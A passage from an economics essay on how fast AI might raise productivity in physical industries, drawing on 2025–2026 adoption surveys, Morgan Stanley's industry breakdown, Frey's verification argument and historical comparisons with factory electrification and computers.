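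Investors have to build before they know how large demand will be. According to Denain and Rivière, reducer makers' current plans would raise output to roughly twice today's level by 2028 and four times by 2030. That is far less than the 10- to 30-fold increase Denain and Rivière consider possible if demand surges. A company that expands thirtyfold will lose most of its money if the robots still drop parts. In the Second World War, manufacturers had guaranteed customers, and the United States still took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry.

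Binder replies that high returns would attract money quickly and that growth can start with little money. In a simplified version of the transition model, investing 13 percent of GDP in self-expanding factories doubles the economy's output in about five years. Investing only 0.1 percent still doubles it in about twelve years, because the factories reinvest everything they make. A few investors could therefore start the process without waiting for the rest. But the first factories would have to produce nearly all of their own parts and machine tools, or keep buying them from suppliers that had not yet decided to expand.

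## What industry data show so far, and how long earlier technologies took

Robots that build robots are still a forecast, but firms have been able to buy AI for office work since late 2022. If the savings from this AI are spreading to manufacturing, logistics and energy, official statistics should begin to show it.

The signs should appear in a rough order: firms start to use AI, then produce more from the same inputs, then charge less relative to everyone else. Engineering and law firms should go through these stages before pump makers, trucking companies and power plants do. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, suggest watching for a widening productivity gap between the industries whose work AI can most easily do and the rest. If the savings then spread, the gap should narrow as productivity growth in the physical sectors speeds up.

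### Booms that look like spread

Output per worker can rise when firms have not become any better at what they do. Leaving aside changes in workers' skills, economists divide its growth into two parts:

*growth in output per worker = capital's share of income × growth in capital per worker + growth in TFP*

The first part is *capital deepening*. If a pump factory gives each worker 10 percent more machinery, and capital receives a third of income, output per worker rises by about 3.3 percent with no change in TFP. A company that fills data centres with chips gets the same effect on a far larger scale, even if its customers' factories don't benefit.

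Business cycles can also distort productivity figures. A pump maker might keep all its workers through a slump that cuts output from 100 pumps a week to 80. When orders recover, output per worker rises 25 percent, which only returns it to its earlier level.

The spread of these gains can also be hard to see in industry data. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer a service firm's output from its revenue, so a fall in fees can look like a fall in production. And if AI helps a pump maker design a lighter casing, the gain appears in the machinery figures, where it is hard to tell apart from other improvements.

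### Which firms use AI, and for what

The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The figure for 1 November was 25.0 percent, but by then the bureau had changed its question to ask about "super intelligence", to comply with a presidential order (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Figures from before November 2025 are much lower because the bureau used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services.

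Office-based industries are well ahead of manufacturing in using AI. In May 2026, 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector and 33.9 percent in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14 percent in retail (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) lists professional and technical services, which include law and engineering, among the leaders and manufacturing among the laggards. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (NC Department of Commerce) places manufacturing in the lower half of the national ranking, above transport and construction. Soto and colleagues class utilities, transport and construction as the industries least exposed to AI, and manufacturing as moderately exposed.

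Manufacturing may be catching up. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) found that, among five large sectors, the share of workers using generative AI was growing fastest in manufacturing. Manufacturing also ranks third of seven industries, behind information and finance, in an index of firms' paid AI use compiled by the corporate-card company Ramp (FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026)). However, the index covers only Ramp's customers, who may be more eager to adopt new software than the typical manufacturer.

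How manufacturers use AI matters more here than how many use it. Bonney and colleagues found that 52 percent of firms with AI used it for sales and marketing, and 45 percent for strategy and business development. Production, distribution and sourcing were the least common uses. A manufacturer that counts as an AI user is therefore more likely to use it for marketing than for production. Most firms with AI also told the Census Bureau that they had not changed their operations to use it. Only about 10 percent of businesses answered this survey, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between office and production uses is too large to be explained by which firms replied.

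Use of AI is light as well as uneven. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises a later revision in which executives estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth and expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three years. However, hours of use are becoming a poor measure because an agent can now work for a long time on a single request.

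Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, reached a similar view in work they mostly finished in June 2026. AI use was growing fast, but most firms used it lightly or not at all. Its effects on productivity looked small, and the recent improvement in US productivity had mostly begun before generative AI spread. But they think large and lasting gains are likely.

They also found that software had become more expensive, perhaps partly because its makers had added AI features. Together with higher prices for memory chips and other data-centre inputs, this raised overall inflation. Prices could still fall later, since data centres have to be built before they can be used.

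### The 12 industries behind most US productivity growth

In November 2026 economists at Morgan Stanley divided the US economy into 64 industries and ranked them by exposure to AI. Output per worker in the whole economy grew 2.4 percent in the year to the second quarter, and the 12 most exposed industries contributed 2.0 percentage points of that, or 83 percent. The table gives the figures reported in 中金在线's *美国约83%的生产率增长来自12个高AI暴露行业 其余52个行业增长乏力甚至萎缩* (2026).

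| Industry | One of the 12? | Change in output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing and internet publishing | Yes | +27.0% |
| Securities and investment | Yes | +17.6% |
| Publishing, including software | Yes | About +9% |
| Computer systems design | Yes | About +9% |
| Computer manufacturing | Yes | −1.1% |
| Legal services | Yes | −1.8% |
| Hospitals | No | +0.3% |
| Construction | No | 0% |
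| Trucking | No | −11.4% |
| General merchandise retail | No | −11.8% |

新浪网's *AI是引擎还是杀手？* (2026) names four more of the 12: lending, private education, company management and miscellaneous professional services. Of these ten, only computer manufacturing is a physical sector. Its output per worker was growing 13 percent a year at the end of 2025, but by mid-2026 its output was falling while firms were still hiring.

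Results for knowledge services are mixed. Miscellaneous professional services, the category that normally includes engineering and design, did well, but law firms hired more people without producing more, at least as statisticians measure output.

The 12 industries are large, which makes the 83 percent less lopsided than it sounds. The bank puts their growth at 7 to 8 percent, so they must make up roughly a quarter of the economy to contribute 2.0 points. The other 52 industries would then have grown slowly, by about half a percent on average.

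The exposed industries' share of the growth has been rising. The bank's first analysis, reported in *The uncomfortable truth about AI and the American worker* (Lichtenberg, 2026), put their contribution at 0.7 points in 2024 and 1.7 in 2025. That looks like the widening gap that Soto and colleagues suggest watching for, although the three groups of industries had kept to fairly steady trends in Soto and colleagues' own figures, published in July.

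Morgan Stanley attributes most of the growth to capital deepening rather than to firms changing how they work. The fastest-growing industries in the table build AI, sell it or trade shares in the companies that do, so an investment boom would lift them even if AI were of little use to anyone else. The bank also found that employment has started to fall in data processing, software and lending, probably because AI is replacing people, but it considers the effect minor so far.

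The figures for the physical sectors are hard to interpret. No technology makes truckers 11 percent less productive in a year, so the fall must come from weak demand for freight or from unreliable data. A recovery in freight could produce an equally large rise, which some people would probably attribute to AI. Commodity prices caused a similar problem in Highfill and Samuels's price comparison.

### Frey's verification bottleneck

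Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, expects AI to do less for productivity than computers did. A spreadsheet adds up its inputs correctly, even if the inputs are bad, and a source found online is the same as the one in the library. AI, however, can produce a wrong answer that looks right. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) argues that an expert must therefore check the answer, which takes some, and sometimes all, of the time saved.

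Frey cites a study of customer-support staff, whose productivity rose about 14 percent with an AI assistant, and a trial in which experienced programmers took about 19 percent longer with AI. Support answers are standardised and easy to check, while the programmers spent much of their time reviewing and correcting the AI's output. The trial used tools from early 2025, and programming agents have become much better since then, so its result is a poor guide to software work today. The need to check AI's work still limits productivity gains wherever a mistake is expensive and hard to spot.

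In the physical sectors, how easily work can be checked depends on the task. Geometry software can check a milling program in minutes, and a gauge can check the finished part. A flaw in a 20-year power contract may not show up until year 15. Checking should therefore hold back legal work and safety approvals more than machine programming. It could become cheaper as people build better simulations and test rigs.

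Frey's main evidence that AI has not yet raised productivity is a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure meant to exclude the effect of working people and machines harder in good times. This measure grew 0.2 percent over the year to the end of 2025, while the ordinary measure grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter. Frey describes both as labour productivity, but the bank makes this adjustment to total factor productivity, so some of the difference is probably due to growth in capital per worker.

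Headline productivity growth has since improved a great deal. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent and labour costs per unit of output fell 0.7 percent, 中金在线 reports. If that lasted, firms would have room to cut prices. But in October Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, still found no acceleration in the cycle-adjusted figures, according to Orrell. Frey's number is therefore out of date for headline growth, though his conclusion about the underlying trend has held up so far. Adjusted figures fluctuate from year to year and statisticians often revise them, so a few more years of data could change that conclusion.

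### Electric motors and computers

The best-known precedent for a long delay is factory electrification, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half.

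At first, many factories replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the long overhead shaft, with belts running from it to each machine. Machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, often on several floors of a heavily built mill, and the whole shaft turned even if only one lathe was in use. The larger savings came when each machine had its own motor. A factory could then use a lighter, single-storey building, arrange its machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. Owners had little reason to make this change while their old mills were sound, and power did not become much cheaper in real terms until the 1910s.

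Total factor productivity growth in US manufacturing was about 5 percentage points a year faster in 1919–1929 than in the decade before. David linked roughly half of that acceleration to growth in electric motors.

The historian Alexander Field found that manufacturing produced nearly all of the growth in total factor productivity in the 1920s, but only about half between 1929 and 1941, when transport, utilities and trade contributed much more. This pattern looks like a technology spreading from factories to the rest of the economy, half a century after the first power stations. But in a 2019 paper, Gerben Bakker, Nicholas Crafts and Pieter Woltjer recalculated growth from 1899 to 1941 and found that it was slower than earlier estimates suggested and already widely shared among industries. They rejected the idea that a single technology such as electricity drove the growth. If they are right,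 some of the long delay that people attribute to electrification has other causes.

| | Electricity in US factories | Computers in US business |
|---|---|---|
| First commercial supply | 1882 | 1951 |
| Costs fall | Mainly from the 1910s | Rapidly throughout |
| Firms reorganise | Mainly in the 1920s | Late 1980s and 1990s |
| Productivity growth jumps | 1919–1929 | About 1995–2004 |

Computers also took about 40 years to speed up growth in output per hour, or only 14 if the count starts with the IBM personal computer in 1981. Output per hour then grew roughly 3 percent a year, about twice the earlier rate, before slowing again. If the count for AI starts with ChatGPT's release in 2022, a 14-year delay would put the jump in 2036 and a 40-year delay would put it in 2062. This comparison depends most on the starting date, and no choice is obviously correct.

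Reorganisation is a better-supported explanation for the delay. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over a single year, computers raised a firm's output by about as much as expected from their cost. Over five to seven years, the gain was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attributed this to the new procedures, training and supplier relationships that firms had built around the machines. The drop in productivity that McElheran and colleagues found in factories that adopted AI could be an early stage of the same process.

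The computer boom also shows that gains can start in a few industries and still bring wider benefits. In 2001 the McKinsey Global Institute attributed nearly all of the acceleration after 1995 to six industries, fewer than Morgan Stanley's 12. But two of the six were wholesaling and retailing, which move physical goods and mostly bought their computers from others. No industry like that stands out in the 2026 figures. If trucking or machinery began to grow as fast as software, without a rebound in demand to explain it, that would be much stronger evidence that the gains are spreading.

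Even if AI succeeds completely, its share of spending may shrink, as computers' share has. The economist Diane Coyle writes in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that people had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light in the mid-19th century, but less than half a second by the late 20th. Electricity generation is now about 2 percent of British GDP.

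### Whether AI will spread faster

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform the economy, but only as fast as people and organisations change, not as fast as models improve. They don't treat the obstacles as fixed, and want to know, for example, how to speed up clinical trials that delay new drugs. They criticise both people who defend existing institutions for their own sake and people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. Two of the three had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

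The evidence on AI use so far supports those who expect it to change industry slowly. AI's capabilities have improved greatly since 2022, yet most firms that use it have not reorganised around it, and firms that do not plan to use it most often say that it does not apply to their business. Some of these firms surely have not recognised how they could use it, and that can take a long time to change.

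There are still good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. Mill owners had to install wiring and motors, whereas offices already have computers and internet access. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of American adults aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by late 2024, a faster start than personal computers or the internet had. If the Census figure keeps rising by about 8 percentage points a year, half of US firms will use AI by late 2029. Electric motors in factories took 20 years to go from 5 percent to half. The two measures are hardly comparable, though, because a firm counts as using AI even if it tried a chatbot only once in two weeks, which is a much smaller change than running a factory on electricity.

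Unlike a motor, AI can also do some of the reorganising, such as writing new procedures, connecting old software to new, training staff and planning a better factory layout. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that superintelligent AI would bring changes too large for earlier technologies to be a good guide. If AI could run a whole firm, new firms could start without old habits to change, and established ones would have to copy them or close.

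This argument is strongest for law, design and engineering, where a new firm needs little more than computers and customers. A new foundry must buy furnaces that existing foundries already have. Suppose an old machine costs $50,000 a year to run, while a new one costs $30,000 a year to run plus $25,000 a year to pay for. The new machine costs $55,000 a year in total, so the owner keeps the old one until it wears out. If machines last 20 years and owners replace an equal number each year, half of them will still be old after a decade. But if AI cuts the new machine's running cost to $20,000, its total falls to $45,000 and the owner saves money by scrapping the old one immediately. A large enough improvement could therefore greatly shorten the delay in the physical sectors, if manufacturers can build the replacement machines fast enough.
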